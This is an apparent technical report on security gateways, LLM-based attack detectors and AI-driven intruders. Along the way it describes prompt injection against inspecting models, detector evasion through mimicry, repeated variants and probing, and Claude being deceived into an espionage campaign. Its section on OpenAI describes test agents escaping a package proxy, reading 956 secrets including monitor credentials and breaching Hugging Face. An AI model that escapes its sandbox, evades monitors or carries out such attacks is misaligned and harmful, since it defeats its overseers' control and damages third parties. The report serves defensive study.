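A language model can judge what a message is meant to do, which might narrow the semantic gap. *An Evaluation of the Semantic Understanding Capabilities of Large Language Models* (Sun, Yao and colleagues, 2026) tested four models from outside developers on 117 working web attacks and 75 harmless requests. The models caught 94.9% to 98.3% of the attacks but also flagged 28% to 40% of the harmless requests. ModSecurity, with a standard set of rules, caught 96.6% of the attacks and flagged 20% of the harmless requests.

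On 75 harmless requests, ModSecurity raised 15 false alerts and the best model raised 21. With so few requests, that difference could be due to chance. Chance is less likely to explain the worst model's 30. In a separate task, the models rated the severity of attacks and harmless requests, and their ratings were too high in 41% to 60% of cases. A defender who used these ratings to decide which alerts to read first would often start with the wrong ones.

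Models sometimes missed attacks that they could explain. Sun and colleagues asked all four models to explain the eight attacks that at least one of them had missed. For four of the eight, every model named the attack correctly and explained it well. The models had originally been asked whether each request was an exploitable attack, which depends partly on the application behind the gateway, and they can't see that application.

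Detection rates also depend heavily on the choice of attacks. *Protecting Web Applications using a Multimodal AI-based System* (2026) reports that an AI classifier caught 96.9% of database injection attacks, and gives 87.9% for ModSecurity as a reference. Yet in the test by Sun and colleagues, ModSecurity's detection rate at the same default strictness was 96.6%, close to the classifier's.

The case for using a model is stronger where nobody has spent years writing rules. *Governed MCP* (Son, 2026) puts a gateway for AI agents' tool calls into the core of an experimental operating system. The gateway first checks each call's form, the agent's permissions and call rate, and whether the call matches any on a list of known attack patterns. It then uses a language model with about seven billion parameters to judge whether the action is dangerous, and finally applies twelve written policies.

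The model doesn't write an answer. The gateway asks it whether the action is dangerous and reads the scores it gives to two possible next words, "Safe" and "Dangerous". It subtracts the first from the second and corrects for the model's general leaning towards one of them, measured beforehand on empty inputs. A standard formula converts the adjusted difference, s, into a confidence between 0 and 1:

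```
p = 1 / (1 + e^(−s))
```

The gateway blocks a call if the model answers "Dangerous" with a confidence p above 0.90. If p is between 0.70 and 0.90, it allows the call and logs a warning. In an early run, a command to overwrite a whole disk with zeros scored 6.2, a confidence of 0.998, although it matched no known attack pattern. A command that hid every file in a website's folder by renaming it scored −1.3, a confidence of about 0.21. The gateway allowed this command because renaming files is usually harmless.

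Son tested the gateway on 37 dangerous calls and 64 harmless ones. It caught 30 of the dangerous calls with the model and 10 without it, but wrongly blocked 9 harmless calls. This shows that the model adds a lot to Son's own small set of rules, whereas Sun and colleagues compared their models with a mature set. Son also wrote the labels, and no outside team has tried to defeat the gateway. In another of Son's tests, on 260 operating system actions, the gateway caught 96% of the dangerous ones and flagged none of the 84 harmless ones.

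The table shows recent results that include both error rates. The last column gives the number of false alarms each false-positive rate would produce in a million harmless messages. MindGuard looks for poisoned tool descriptions by examining the agent model's internal attention patterns. Its figures come from Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş's survey of published defences.

| Detector | Test data | Detection rate | False-positive rate | False alerts per million |
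|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graph classifier (Ma) | 6,432 requests to a test shop | 88.5–99.6%, by attack type | 5.3% | 53,000 |
| ModSecurity rules (Sun and colleagues) | 117 attacks, 75 harmless web requests | 96.6% | 20% | 200,000 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max (Sun and colleagues) | Same | 95.7% | 28% | 280,000 |
| GLM 5.2 (Sun and colleagues) | Same | 98.3% | 40% | 400,000 |
| Governed MCP (Son) | 37 dangerous, 64 harmless tool calls | 81% | 14% | 140,000 |
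| MindGuard (Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş) | MCPTox, a set of attacks through tool descriptions | 91.2% | 0.9% | 9,000 |

The tests differ too much to rank the detectors, and some used deliberately difficult harmless messages. Still, the lowest false-positive rate in the table is 450 times the 0.002% that the shop needs. Small tests couldn't confirm such a low rate. A detector that flags none of 84 harmless messages may still have an actual false-positive rate of 3.5%. To be reasonably sure of a rate below 0.002%, a tester would have to run about 150,000 harmless messages without a false alert.

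A detector can also appear more accurate by passing difficult cases to people. CASCADE can allow a message, block it or refer it to a person. Without its language model, its false-positive rate was 1.51% counting only blocked messages and 11.70% counting referrals too. It therefore referred about 10% of harmless messages, which would mean 100,000 referrals a day in the shop. Adding the language model to review some of the doubtful cases turned 1,492 referrals into blocks. This left people fewer messages to review, but the numbers of harmless and malicious messages flagged did not change.

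Models are also slow. Son's model takes 358 milliseconds per call, while the gateway's other checks take 0.0113 milliseconds in total. One copy of the model can check about 2.8 calls a second, so the shop would need at least five copies to keep up with its average of 12 requests a second, and more at busy times. CASCADE's reviewing model took 2.5 seconds per message. By comparison, *Rethinking Web Application Firewalls* (2026) measured an average delay of 4.6 milliseconds for ModSecurity with about 700 rules. The shop could use a model only for rare and risky messages such as refunds, or run it on copies of the traffic to raise alerts afterwards.

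A language model that inspects messages also has to read text that an attacker may have written to influence it. For example, an attacker could write in a delivery note that the security team has already approved the order. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), explains that current language models "simply do not enforce a security boundary" between instructions and data in a prompt. A developer can tell the model to ignore instructions in the message, but can't guarantee that it will.

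The safest design lets the model add restrictions but never remove them. In Son's gateway, a call refused by an earlier check is blocked without the model judging it. CASCADE's model can't release a message that another check has blocked. An attacker who fools the model still has to get past the ordinary rules. Reading only two scores from the model also limits the damage, because a deceived model can give a wrong verdict but can't call tools or send messages. Son's gateway does not yet inspect what tools send back to the agent, a common route for planted instructions.

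### False alarms from legitimate AI agents

Companies' own AI agents now do many things that detection rules treat as signs of an intruder. *When the Whole Company Adopts AI* (Fishbein, 2026) reports on a study of about 16.9 million alerts for Intezer, a company that sells automated alert handling. About 73,000 of the alerts, or 0.43%, involved AI tools, and the monthly number of these rose by 685% between February and June 2026.

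Of the AI-related alerts, 94.1% were false alarms and 5.8% pointed to risky behaviour. Only 0.02%, or about 15 alerts, were real attacks. None of these came from a company's own agent. The attacks that Fishbein describes as real were fraudulent emails that used the names of AI companies as bait. Intezer classified the alerts itself and benefits if companies feel overwhelmed by them, so the exact split should be treated with some caution. Sophos, another security company, found the same pattern in a week of its own data, according to The Hacker News' *AI Coding Agents Found Triggering Endpoint Security Rules Built to Catch Attackers* (2026).

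Many of the rules date from before such agents existed. The genuine installer for Anthropic's Claude desktop program set off a ransomware alert at several companies. Another rule flagged a coding agent's routine script as a hidden remote connection. A single rule at one customer produced 55% of all alerts with a "critical" verdict, and the activity that set it off was a developer's agent preparing its workspace.

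The risky cases are harder to dismiss because an intruder might have done exactly the same things. One agent doing legitimate work needed a single token and copied every password and key stored on a Mac into a temporary file. Another program, also doing legitimate work, opened a tunnel from a company computer to the public internet. Staff who silence the rules to stop the false alarms may miss the next case like these.

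Most of Fishbein's examples come from monitors on people's computers, but gateways will face the same difficulty. A coding agent that downloads 200 packages in an hour, or retries a refused request in several ways, can look like an intruder to an egress proxy or a package mirror. If the agent uses a developer's credentials, the gateway can't easily distinguish its requests from the developer's. Training a model on this traffic would reduce false alerts but would also make an intruder's agent look more normal.

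Fishbein recommends running agents in isolated environments with restricted access, partly because this makes their actions easier to distinguish from their users' actions. The shop could also give each agent its own credential. The refund assistant's calls would then form a small, regular pattern, and the monitor could apply a strict threshold to them without raising an alert every time a developer's coding agent installs a library.

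## What changes when the attacker is an AI that adapts?

Most detector tests use a fixed list of attacks. An AI-driven intruder chooses each message based on what happened to the last one, and it can keep trying for hours at little cost. A gateway that does well against a fixed list may do much worse against an intruder that adapts.

### Intrusions reported so far

In *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025), Anthropic disclosed that a group it calls GTG-1002, and believes is sponsored by the Chinese state, had used Claude to attack other organisations. The group convinced Claude that it was helping a security firm with defensive tests. According to *Anthropic disrupts first documented case of large scale AI orchestrated cyberattack*, a summary by the law firm Paul, Weiss, Claude did 80 to 90% of the work, and the group targeted about 30 organisations,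 including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed only a handful of successful break-ins.

At its busiest, Claude made thousands of requests, often several a second. It also sometimes claimed to have found passwords that didn't work, and a gateway can count the failed logins when such passwords are tried. But the targets' gateways received only the resulting traffic, while Anthropic could read the instructions the group gave Claude. If an attacker runs an open model on their own machines, no AI company can read the instructions.

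A year later, Palo Alto Networks' research team, Unit 42, described several campaigns in which attackers used autonomous agents to break into different kinds of system. The agents used standard tools but left distinct traces (Dekel and Fakterman, 2026, *Recent Trends and Tactics of Agentic AI Attacks*). Existing signatures for those tools should therefore still catch some of this activity. Signatures based on the agents' own traces will probably stop working sooner, because attackers can change the agent software.

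On 24 November 2026, the NCSC reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that the attackers were using "agentic offensive frameworks", programs designed for authorised security testing that let a language model run hacking tools. The NCSC found that these programs worked faster and searched more thoroughly than people, learned immediately from failures and cost little to run. However, none of the weaknesses they exploited were new, and good security practice would have prevented nearly everything the agency had seen.

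This makes it more urgent for the shop to fix old mistakes. The NCSC warned that an AI system can take minutes to find a forgotten key or unprotected API that might once have gone unnoticed for years. The temporary exception for a warehouse partner, which now admits requests from anyone, is one such weakness.

### A test network with nobody on watch

A week later, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published results from its hardest cyber range, a simulated company network for testing hacking ability. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models broke into the network in every completed run. Unlike earlier ranges, this one had no deliberate weak route. AISI had switched off the safeguards that limit the models' help with hacking in public use.

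*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes a network with separate corporate, management and research sections, encrypted or signed internal traffic, and automated protection on its computers. The AI models started with a connection to the network but no passwords, and had to gain control of the research section's Windows computers. They formed hypotheses, tested them and built their own tools. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

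A mistake in the router's settings let the attackers send traffic that appeared to come from inside the network and so reach protected services directly. A gateway that identifies callers only by network address is vulnerable to the same trick, which is a good reason to give every component its own key.

The range can't measure the effect of monitoring because it had no security team, human or AI, to respond to intrusions. A model that set off a thousand alerts could succeed as well as one that set off none. AISI had already noted that its ranges carried no penalty for triggering alerts. The network also had no real users, so it had no ordinary traffic for an intruder to imitate or for a monitor to flag by mistake. Adding a monitor would have been only a partial test, because nobody could have measured its false-positive rate on realistic traffic.

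Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) quotes AISI's view that the results are "a floor, not a ceiling". That is a reasonable view of the models' ability to find a way in, but the test doesn't show how well they can stay hidden. The results do make the NCSC's November statement less reassuring, because these models devised new techniques instead of relying on familiar weaknesses. The agency's next post, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*, says that progress in AI "changes the risk calculus for all organisations".

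### What an attacker learns from a refusal

Suppose an intruder wants to get a database command past the shop's WAF and can write it in many different ways. If each variant has an independent chance p of passing, the chance that at least one of n variants passes is:

```
1 − (1 − p)^n

p = 0.01, n = 5       4.9%
p = 0.01, n = 300    95.1%
```

A person writing variants of a request by hand might give up after a dozen, but a program that sends one a second can try 300 in five minutes. If each variant independently has a 1% chance of getting through, the program has about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. Locking out a caller after five refusals reduces that chance to about 5%.

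The 95% depends on the variants being independent, which they rarely are. Many will share whatever feature the gateway detects, so if one fails, the others probably will too. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the gateway's rules have no gap, and that if they do have one, each variant has a 2% chance of passing. The average chance for a single variant is still 1%, but the chance that at least one of 300 gets through falls to about 50%. The chance for five tries barely changes, at 4.8%. Extra tries don't help against an exact rule, such as the shop's limit on charges, unless the two parsers disagree.

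Learning by the attacker has the opposite effect. *ZERO-APT* (2026) tested an AI attacker that used each block to rule out one path and then looked for another, so its later attempts were better chosen than its first. The defender can learn too, as Vercel did during its bounty, so the attacker's chance of success may rise or fall as attempts continue.

How much an attacker learns from each attempt depends on the gateway's reply. Suppose a message has ten features that the attacker can either alter or leave alone, and only one combination will pass. If the gateway returns a suspicion score that changes with each feature separately, the attacker can test the features one at a time and finish in about ten tries. If the gateway only accepts or refuses, the attacker may have to try as many as 1,024 combinations.

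### Mimicry

An intruder can also avoid refusals by making an attack resemble normal traffic. David Wagner and Paolo Soto called this mimicry in 2002. Some detectors learned which short sequences of requests a program normally made to its operating system, and raised an alert at any unfamiliar sequence. Wagner and Soto showed that an attacker who knew how such a detector worked could pad an attack with useless requests until every short sequence in it was familiar.

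Later researchers extended the idea to other learned detectors. In 2006 Prahlad Fogla and colleagues disguised attacks to evade detectors trained on how often each byte value appears in normal traffic. Battista Biggio and colleagues showed in 2013 that someone who knows a classifier's inner workings can calculate which small changes to an input will lower its score fastest. In 2017 Nicolas Papernot and colleagues showed that an attacker can manage without that knowledge. They sent a classifier many inputs, trained a copy on its outputs and used the copy to work out the changes. Changes that fooled the copy often also fooled the original. Every response from a gateway can therefore help an attacker build a copy of its detector.

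Network attackers have less freedom than someone altering a photograph, because the changed message still has to work as an attack. Some goals are also hard to disguise. The shop's rule lets the order service read at most 50 more addresses an hour than the number of orders it receives. An intruder who stays within that limit needs 800 hours, or about 33 days, to take forty thousand addresses. An AI system can wait that long, but it loses the advantage of speed and gives the defenders a month to find it by other means. If it wants only one secret key, it can hide the key in 26 plausible delivery offers, and imitating normal traffic barely slows it down.

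An intruder inside the order service is well placed to mimic normal traffic, because real orders pass through it all day. How well current AI systems do this is unclear. Irregular, a company that tests the hacking abilities of AI models, now includes evasion in its tests. According to Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the model solved 20 of 22 short tasks at least once. The tasks covered evasion, network attacks and finding flaws. The model therefore failed every attempt on at most two evasion tasks, but a short task is much easier than staying hidden in a company's traffic for a month.

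### Tests with active defenders

A few researchers have tested AI attackers in monitored networks where something could respond to them. In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026), Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues ran an attacker based on Claude Opus 4.6 against two simulated networks. It had an hour to capture "flags", markers planted on the computers. They then repeated the attack with AI defenders that could read logs, change firewall rules, stop programs and replace passwords. The table shows the flags captured.

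| Defence | Network of 6 computers | Network of 30 computers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 of 6 | 20 of 30 |
| One defender, on one computer | 4 of 6 | 18 to 21 of 30 |
| A separate defender on every computer | 0 of 6 | 0 of 30 |
| One defender in control of every computer | 0 of 6 | 0 of 30 |

The defender on a single computer was meant to guard a chokepoint, but the attacker could go around it. In the small network, the attacker moved to a second web server with the same flaw. In the large one, ten web servers shared the flaw and the defender protected at most one of them. The results are weak evidence about a gateway that all traffic must pass through, but they show how fast an AI attacker will find a route that avoids a gateway.

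The zeros overstate how well the defences worked, because the score counted only captured flags. A defence that shut down the whole business could still get full marks. In the larger network, the defenders stopped the attack by setting firewalls to refuse traffic by default, which made every server unreachable. A shop that did this would also keep out its customers. Many of the researchers also work for Alias Robotics, which develops AI security products, including one of the defending models.

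The same team also used more realistic ranges and gave the defenders a 30-minute head start. On a simulated company network, a defender based on Opus 4.6 reduced the number of compromised computers by 45% and slowed the attacker by a factor of three. A smaller defending model detected the attacker ten times faster but failed to replace stolen passwords and locked itself out, so the attacker still took 11 of 13 computers, as many as with no defender.

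In *Synthetic APTs*, Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2026) followed this with 20 runs in which the attacker imitated one of five known hacking groups. All ten attacks on the company network succeeded, and all ten on a military network failed or reached a stalemate, regardless of which group the attacker imitated or which model was defending. The network's design apparently mattered more than the defender's skill. In eight of the ten successful attacks, the attacker took over the defenders' own monitoring software and used it to send commands.

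AISI has also tested AI attackers against its own monitoring, in an exact copy of the defences around its research platform. The attackers started with an ordinary researcher's access and tried to reach other people's data. One model found a five-step attack for under £150. AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* reports that a basic commercial alerting system flagged none of the autonomous agent's activity. A more advanced system flagged some of it, such as repeated attempts to take on other credentials. The agent was not trying to stay hidden, so a stealthier one might have triggered fewer alerts.

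All these tests are small, and those with active defenders used an older model than the two that beat Zero Energy. They don't establish how often a well-run monitor would catch the best current attackers.

### Lockouts and quiet refusals

A lockout limits tries per identity, so its value depends on how hard it is for an attacker to get more identities. At the shop's public edge, an identity may be an email account or a network address, and an attacker can get plenty of both. If the variants are independent and each identity allows five tries, an attacker has an even chance of success with 14 identities and is back to a 95% chance with 60. Between the shop's components, each identity is a secret key that the intruder has to steal.

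Temporary lockouts help too. If each one lasts an hour, an attacker with one identity needs about two and a half days instead of five minutes to make 300 tries. A program can keep trying for that long, but the delay gives staff time to notice the 300 refusals.

An attacker can also trigger a lockout deliberately. Anyone who sends five bad passwords in a customer's name can shut that customer out. If the gateway locks out the whole order service, an intruder in that service can halt the shop's sales by sending five malformed charges. The shop can reduce this risk by running several copies of the service, each with its own key. The gateway then suspends only the copy that sent the malformed charges, and the operator replaces it with a clean one.

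Inside the shop, even one refusal is worth investigating, because an uncompromised order service should almost never send a message that the gateway refuses. At the public edge, refusals are routine because customers mistype things.

The gateway can also reveal less when it refuses a request by giving every caller the same short message and recording the real reason in its log. Honest users then get less help fixing their mistakes, so the message might include a reference number that support staff can look up.

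The timing of a refusal can also reveal the reason for it. In Son's gateway for AI agents, the language model takes about a third of a second to check a message, far longer than the ordinary checks. An attacker who waits that long for a refusal can guess that the message passed every written rule and failed only the model's check. Making all refusals take the same time hides this, but the attacker still learns that the message was refused. A passive sensor reveals less to the attacker but can't stop the message.

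### Decoys

A decoy is a fake key, file or server that no honest user needs, so any use of it suggests an intruder. *Optional Traps* (Ghifiardi, 2026) tested decoys in front of a small records service with a planted flaw, a debug page that gave away a real key. In the main experiment, a small language model tried to export the records 20 times under each of three conditions. It succeeded in every attempt with the flaw in place and in none when the gateway blocked the page.

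In the third condition, the page gave out a fake key, and if anyone used it, the gateway cut them off for 15 minutes. The attacker again failed in all 20 attempts, and the gateway identified and cut it off in 19 of them. Fixing the flaw had already prevented the theft, so the decoy helped only by exposing the attacker. But nobody can fix a flaw they haven't found, and in that case a decoy might give the only early warning.

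The placement of the decoys mattered. In an earlier trial, Ghifiardi left the real leak open and put decoys beside it. A different model ignored every decoy, took the real key and exported the records in six requests. In another trial, a legitimate AI agent that already had the correct key found the fake one, used it instead and was cut off. Decoys traditionally produce few false alarms because honest people have no reason to touch them, but a helpful agent may use any key it finds.

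Ghifiardi's models had at most 9.7 billion parameters, far fewer than leading models have, and better attackers may be harder to fool. *Say Shibboleth* (2026) cites an attack agent that identified open-source decoy systems in 97% of cases when its prompt listed signs to look for and 19% when it didn't. Some newer decoys adapt to the attacker. *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents* (2026) describes one, AgentSnare, that leads agents to a language model imitating a server. Its developers reported that no attacker exploited the real system in three attempts at each of 15 tasks. A fake key among the shop's real ones may be harder to recognise than a standard decoy server, because real keys are random strings too.

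### Speed, noise and automatic containment

Today's AI attackers are often easy to detect. The NCSC described the activity of current frameworks as noisy, but warned that later ones might prioritise stealth. A program that tries every connection in a few minutes produces far more refusals than a careful person would. The shop's narrow internal links are the best places to catch this, because refusals there should be rare.

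Speed alone no longer identifies an attacker. Companies' own agents also work fast and retry whatever fails, and most of the AI-related alerts in Fishbein's data were false alarms. An attacker can also slow down. A rule against fast activity is still useful, because it catches careless attackers and forces careful ones to take longer.

An attacker's noise helps defenders only if they respond in time. *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (2026) ran AI attackers 400 times against one system. Their routes varied from run to run, so signatures of particular routes would often have missed them. The study suggests watching for the change from scanning to active attack. Defenders had about 30 seconds to act on such an alert, though that figure may not apply elsewhere.

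People rarely respond that quickly. In 2026 the US cybersecurity agency CISA sent the same team of human testers against two organisations at once. IntelFusions' *One SOC caught CISA's red team in 2 minutes. One never did* (2026) reports that one organisation disconnected affected machines within 2 to 20 minutes, while the other never responded. The testers took over the whole Windows network at both. An AI attacker could have made hundreds of requests before even the two-minute response.

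A gateway can block an attacker without human involvement. In Ghifiardi's cloud test, an attacker logged in to a decoy server, and within 303 milliseconds the gateway was refusing the attacker's requests, even though the attacker held a valid key. Another client completed all 100 of its requests without interruption. This was a single measurement, not taken under realistic load.

Automatic containment makes false alerts more harmful. The monitor that raises 1,000 of them a day would cut off up to 1,000 legitimate callers, so the shop should reserve automatic responses for strong signals, such as the use of a fake key or repeated refused requests between its own components. The response should also be narrow and easy to reverse. David Chismon, one of the NCSC's chief technology officers, has warned that autonomous AI defence is not yet mature enough to rely on, and the defender that locked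 itself out is evidence for his view. The gateway can suspend one key for 15 minutes without any AI judgement, and a caller suspended by mistake regains access when the time is up.

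## What happens when the gateway itself is attacked?

A gateway can suspend an intruder's key within a third of a second, but only while the shop controls the gateway. An intruder who takes over the gateway in front of the payment service can read every charge and let any message through without logging it. Every gateway the shop adds is therefore another program it has to defend.

### Why intruders want the gateway

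A gateway has to parse messages from strangers before it can check whether they are harmless, so anyone who can send it a message can try to exploit a flaw in its parser. To inspect encrypted messages it has to decrypt them, which puts customers' addresses and passwords in its memory in readable form, and it often holds keys of its own. It also connects parts of the system that have no other link. An intruder in the front end may have no direct route to the database, but the gateway between them can reach both.

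CISA gives similar reasons for attacks on edge devices, such as firewalls and the VPN gateways that staff use to connect from outside. SANS, a security training organisation, quotes the agency on these devices' "extensive reach into an organization's network and integrations with identity management systems."

Intruders are also harder to detect on these devices, because most of the devices can't run the monitoring software that companies install on laptops and servers. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) reviews a year of break-ins investigated by Mandiant, a part of Google. Some spies used the devices' own traffic-recording functions to collect passwords passing through, so they didn't need to go deeper into the network. The median intrusion in 2025 went unnoticed for 14 days, but intruders using BRICKSTORM malware stayed on network devices for nearly 400 days.

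### Break-ins through network devices

Verizon's *2026 DBIR Executive Summary* (2026) covers more than 22,000 confirmed data breaches, most of them from 2025. Attackers got in by exploiting a software flaw in 31% of the breaches, the most common route. Mandiant's figure is 32%.

Eclypsium (2026), citing Verizon's full report, says that network devices (VPNs, firewalls, routers and switches) accounted for 5% of breaches, up from 1.5% a year earlier. The threefold increase warrants some caution, because part of it comes from a change in how Verizon classifies remote-access cases, and Eclypsium sells protection for such devices. The 5% is still high for so few machines. Laptops and other user devices accounted for slightly less, even though a typical company has far more laptops than firewalls.

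Attackers often know about a flaw before the device's maker does. *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026) counts 90 zero-days in 2025, meaning flaws that attackers exploited before a patch existed. Of these, 21 were in security and networking products. Fourteen affected edge devices, which is probably an undercount because defenders can see little of what happens on them.

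Kutscher estimates that exploitation now starts, on average, seven days before the patch comes out. Verizon found that organisations had fully fixed only 26% of the flaws that CISA lists as under attack, and that the median fix took 43 days. A year earlier, the share fully fixed was 38% overall and about half for exploited flaws in VPNs and similar devices, according to SecurityWeek's *Verizon DBIR Flags Major Patch Delays on VPNs, Edge Appliances*.

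Some devices will never get a patch because their makers no longer support them. CISA's *Reducing the Attack Surface for End-of-Support Edge Devices* (2026), issued with the FBI and the NCSC, warns that state-backed attackers exploit unsupported firewalls and VPN gateways. CISA has ordered US civilian agencies to remove such devices.

People carried out most of these break-ins, and Kutscher does not regard 2025 as a year in which AI directly caused breaches. The figures therefore show how attractive gateways already were to attackers before AI systems became good at finding new flaws.

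### One flaw in several firewalls

In October 2026, attackers began to exploit PHP2Shell, a pair of flaws in PHP. PHP is a programming language used mainly for websites, but several firewall makers build it into their products. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) dates the first attempts to 17 October, four days before PHP's developers released a fix.

That fix did not help firewall owners, who had to wait for each maker to rebuild its own software. *What the PHP2Shell vulnerability means for Fortinet, Cisco and Palo Alto customers* (Zorz, 2026) reported that on 22 October every version of Palo Alto Networks' firewall software was vulnerable and had no patch, while Fortinet and Cisco were still checking their products. *PHP2Shell Attacks Root Palo Alto Firewalls but Fail Against WordPress* (Arghire, 2026) reported that by the end of the month attackers had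 taken full control of some Palo Alto firewalls but had not compromised any site that runs on WordPress, the popular website software written in PHP.

In November, attackers broke into gateways made by Check Point and used destructive software called a wiper. ThreatRoundup's *Your Firewall’s Worst Bugs Aren’t Even Its Vendor’s Code* (2026) reports that some of these attacks then erased the machines that ran the victims' virtual servers.

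ThreatRoundup also summarises Eclypsium's count of security notices from 23 makers of network equipment over five weeks. Of the 38 notices announcing fixes for flaws already under attack, 33 concerned third-party components, mainly PHP, Node.js and OpenSSH. PHP2Shell probably raised that share, because one flaw in PHP leads to a notice from every maker that uses PHP.

### OpenAI's package proxy

An AI system may attack a gateway even if nobody asks it to. OpenAI tests its models' hacking ability in isolated environments, with some safeguards switched off to measure the models' full ability. The AI agents in these tests need to install software packages, so OpenAI gave them an internal package proxy instead of direct access to public sources. In July 2026, agents under test used previously unknown flaws in the proxy to reach the internet, then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts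 AI models and data.

OpenAI later published a detailed account of its alerts and decisions. On 27 June, a monitoring tool reported suspicious network activity. Responders traced it to a hacking test and found that agents were misusing the proxy, but the on-call staff advised that the test could continue. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*, another team had a month earlier seen agents reach the internet without permission.

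The agents kept the proxy so busy that it failed late on 4 July. After an alert on 5 July, responders found that someone or something had gained administrator control of it. They took the proxy offline, revoked the agents' credentials and blocked the vulnerable functions they had found. A rebuilt proxy went into service early on 6 July, and hacking tests resumed the next day. Just after midnight on 8 July, agents used the rebuilt proxy to reach the internet again. Even after the repairs, the agents' isolation depended on a single complicated program having no other vulnerabilities.

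The agents broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. OpenAI's next alert, on 19 July, was about unusual use of accounts connected with the proxy inside its own systems. Less than three hours later, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool's own sensors. Responders stopped the tests. On 20 July they found evidence of the link to Hugging Face and told the company, which had announced the break-in four days earlier.

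The monitoring on 27 June worked, but staff made a mistake in the decision that followed. The mistake is understandable because agents in a hacking test are supposed to behave like intruders, which gave staff an innocent explanation. OpenAI accepts that, with hindsight, some early signals could have led to a faster response.

Many research programs used the same credential for the proxy, so responders could not tell from the credential which program had sent a request. They had to rely on other evidence to tell the agents apart, and they couldn't revoke one agent's access without affecting the rest. If each test had used a separate credential, they could have cut off a single test on 27 June and let the others continue.

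OpenAI removed the shared credential from new work in early July, and after the incident it removed the proxy from that environment. It now requires high-risk tests to run in virtual machines behind two layers of network isolation, one around each test and one around the whole group of machines. These tests have no direct or indirect internet access apart from a controlled service that supplies stored copies of outside material. Other controls are meant to stop a test, or a service it has taken over, from changing its own network limits.

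OpenAI also changed its response to the most serious alerts from a monitor that reads the models' written reasoning. It now expects staff to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Such a rule would probably have stopped the test on 27 June. OpenAI says this monitor would have caught the agents more than a day before they broke into Hugging Face, but that is its own assessment, based on an incident it already understood. A company under attack from outside also can't read the attacker's reasoning.

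### Gateways that relay traffic to AI models

Many AI agents reach their models through a gateway that forwards each request to one of several providers and handles accounts and billing. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (Xie, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains that the client's encrypted connection ends at the gateway, which opens another one to the provider. This gives the gateway's operator access to every prompt, reply and password in readable form.

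A dishonest operator, or an intruder on the operator's machine, can also change the replies. If a model tells a coding agent to run a command, the gateway could substitute another, and the agent would run it with the developer's permissions. Checking the message's form wouldn't catch this, because the altered reply can be well formed. Occasional tests might also miss it, since the gateway can leave most replies unchanged. Xie and colleagues cite an earlier study that found real gateways abusing their position.

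AEGIS is a proposed gateway whose operator can't read the messages passing through it. It handles them in an enclave, an area of a processor that even the machine's operating system can't read or alter. The hardware computes a fingerprint of the code inside the enclave and issues a signed statement of it, called an attestation. Before sending a prompt, a small program on the client's side checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with that of the code it expects. If the fingerprints match, the program sends the prompt over an encrypted connection that ends inside the enclave. The operator's ordinary software still chooses the account and counts usage, but it never receives the prompt or the reply.

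Xie and colleagues tried four kinds of attack by a malicious operator. All four worked against an ordinary gateway and none worked against AEGIS. The code on AEGIS's trusted path adds about 6 milliseconds to each request. At 851 lines, it comes much closer to meeting Anderson's requirement that the code be small than a typical API gateway does.

The attestation proves which code is running, but someone still has to decide whether that code is safe. The researchers planted ten faults for two commercial coding agents to find, and one agent found eight while the other found all ten. AEGIS leaves the length and timing of messages visible to the operator. It assumes that the enclave hardware is sound, and it does not cover malicious providers, models that propose harmful commands by themselves, or attacks that deduce an enclave's contents from physical effects such as power use.

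Unlike AEGIS's clients, the shop operates its own gateways and wants them to inspect the traffic. AEGIS passes on every message unchanged. The shop could put a filter inside an enclave, which would help against an intruder who had taken over the machine around it. But every rule would add code to check, and a hostile message that exploited a flaw in the filter's parser would take effect inside the enclave, where the messages are readable.

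### Less code and fewer keys

The shop can make an ordinary gateway safer by removing features the gateway doesn't use. If the payment gateway has no administration website, it doesn't need PHP, and once PHP is removed, a flaw in PHP can't affect the gateway. The shop can also remove old login methods and message formats that no component sends.

Memory-safe programming languages such as Rust give a gateway only partial protection. They prevent many of the errors in which a program reads or writes the wrong part of its memory. These errors made up about 35% of the zero-days that Charrier and colleagues counted, but that figure covers all products, including web browsers and phones. In security and networking products, the researchers often found missing input checks and incomplete permission checks, both of which are possible in Rust. A formally verified filter rules out missing input checks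 for the messages it handles, but an unverified administration page on the same machine can still have them.

Kodathala's gateway for AI agents holds all the credentials so that agents can't go around it, but an intruder who captures the gateway can use every one of them. The shop can reduce the damage by giving each gateway only the credentials for its own link, making them expire quickly, and limiting what each one permits.

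A system can also avoid letting its gateway forge messages. Kodathala uses HMAC, which attaches a code to each message to show who sent it. Anyone who can check a code can also produce one, because both need the same secret key. A digital signature uses two keys. The order service signs a charge with a private key, and the gateway checks it with a public key that can't create signatures. If the payment service checks the signature again, an intruder in the gateway can read or block charges but can't forge one.

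Normalising a charge at the gateway would invalidate its signature, so the shop can have the order service write each charge in the one standard form before signing it. The gateway then rejects anything in another form instead of correcting it.

### Two barriers in series

Since any gateway may have an unknown flaw, the shop could put a second one behind it. Suppose each misses 5% of attacks. The benefit depends on whether they miss the same ones:

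```
                                    attacks that pass both
independent misses   0.05 × 0.05         0.25%
same flaw in both    0.05                5%
```

Out of 10,000 attacks, 25 would pass both gateways in the first case and 500 in the second. Even if only 1% of attacks exploit a flaw that both gateways share, and their other misses are independent, about 120 would get through, nearly five times as many as with full independence.

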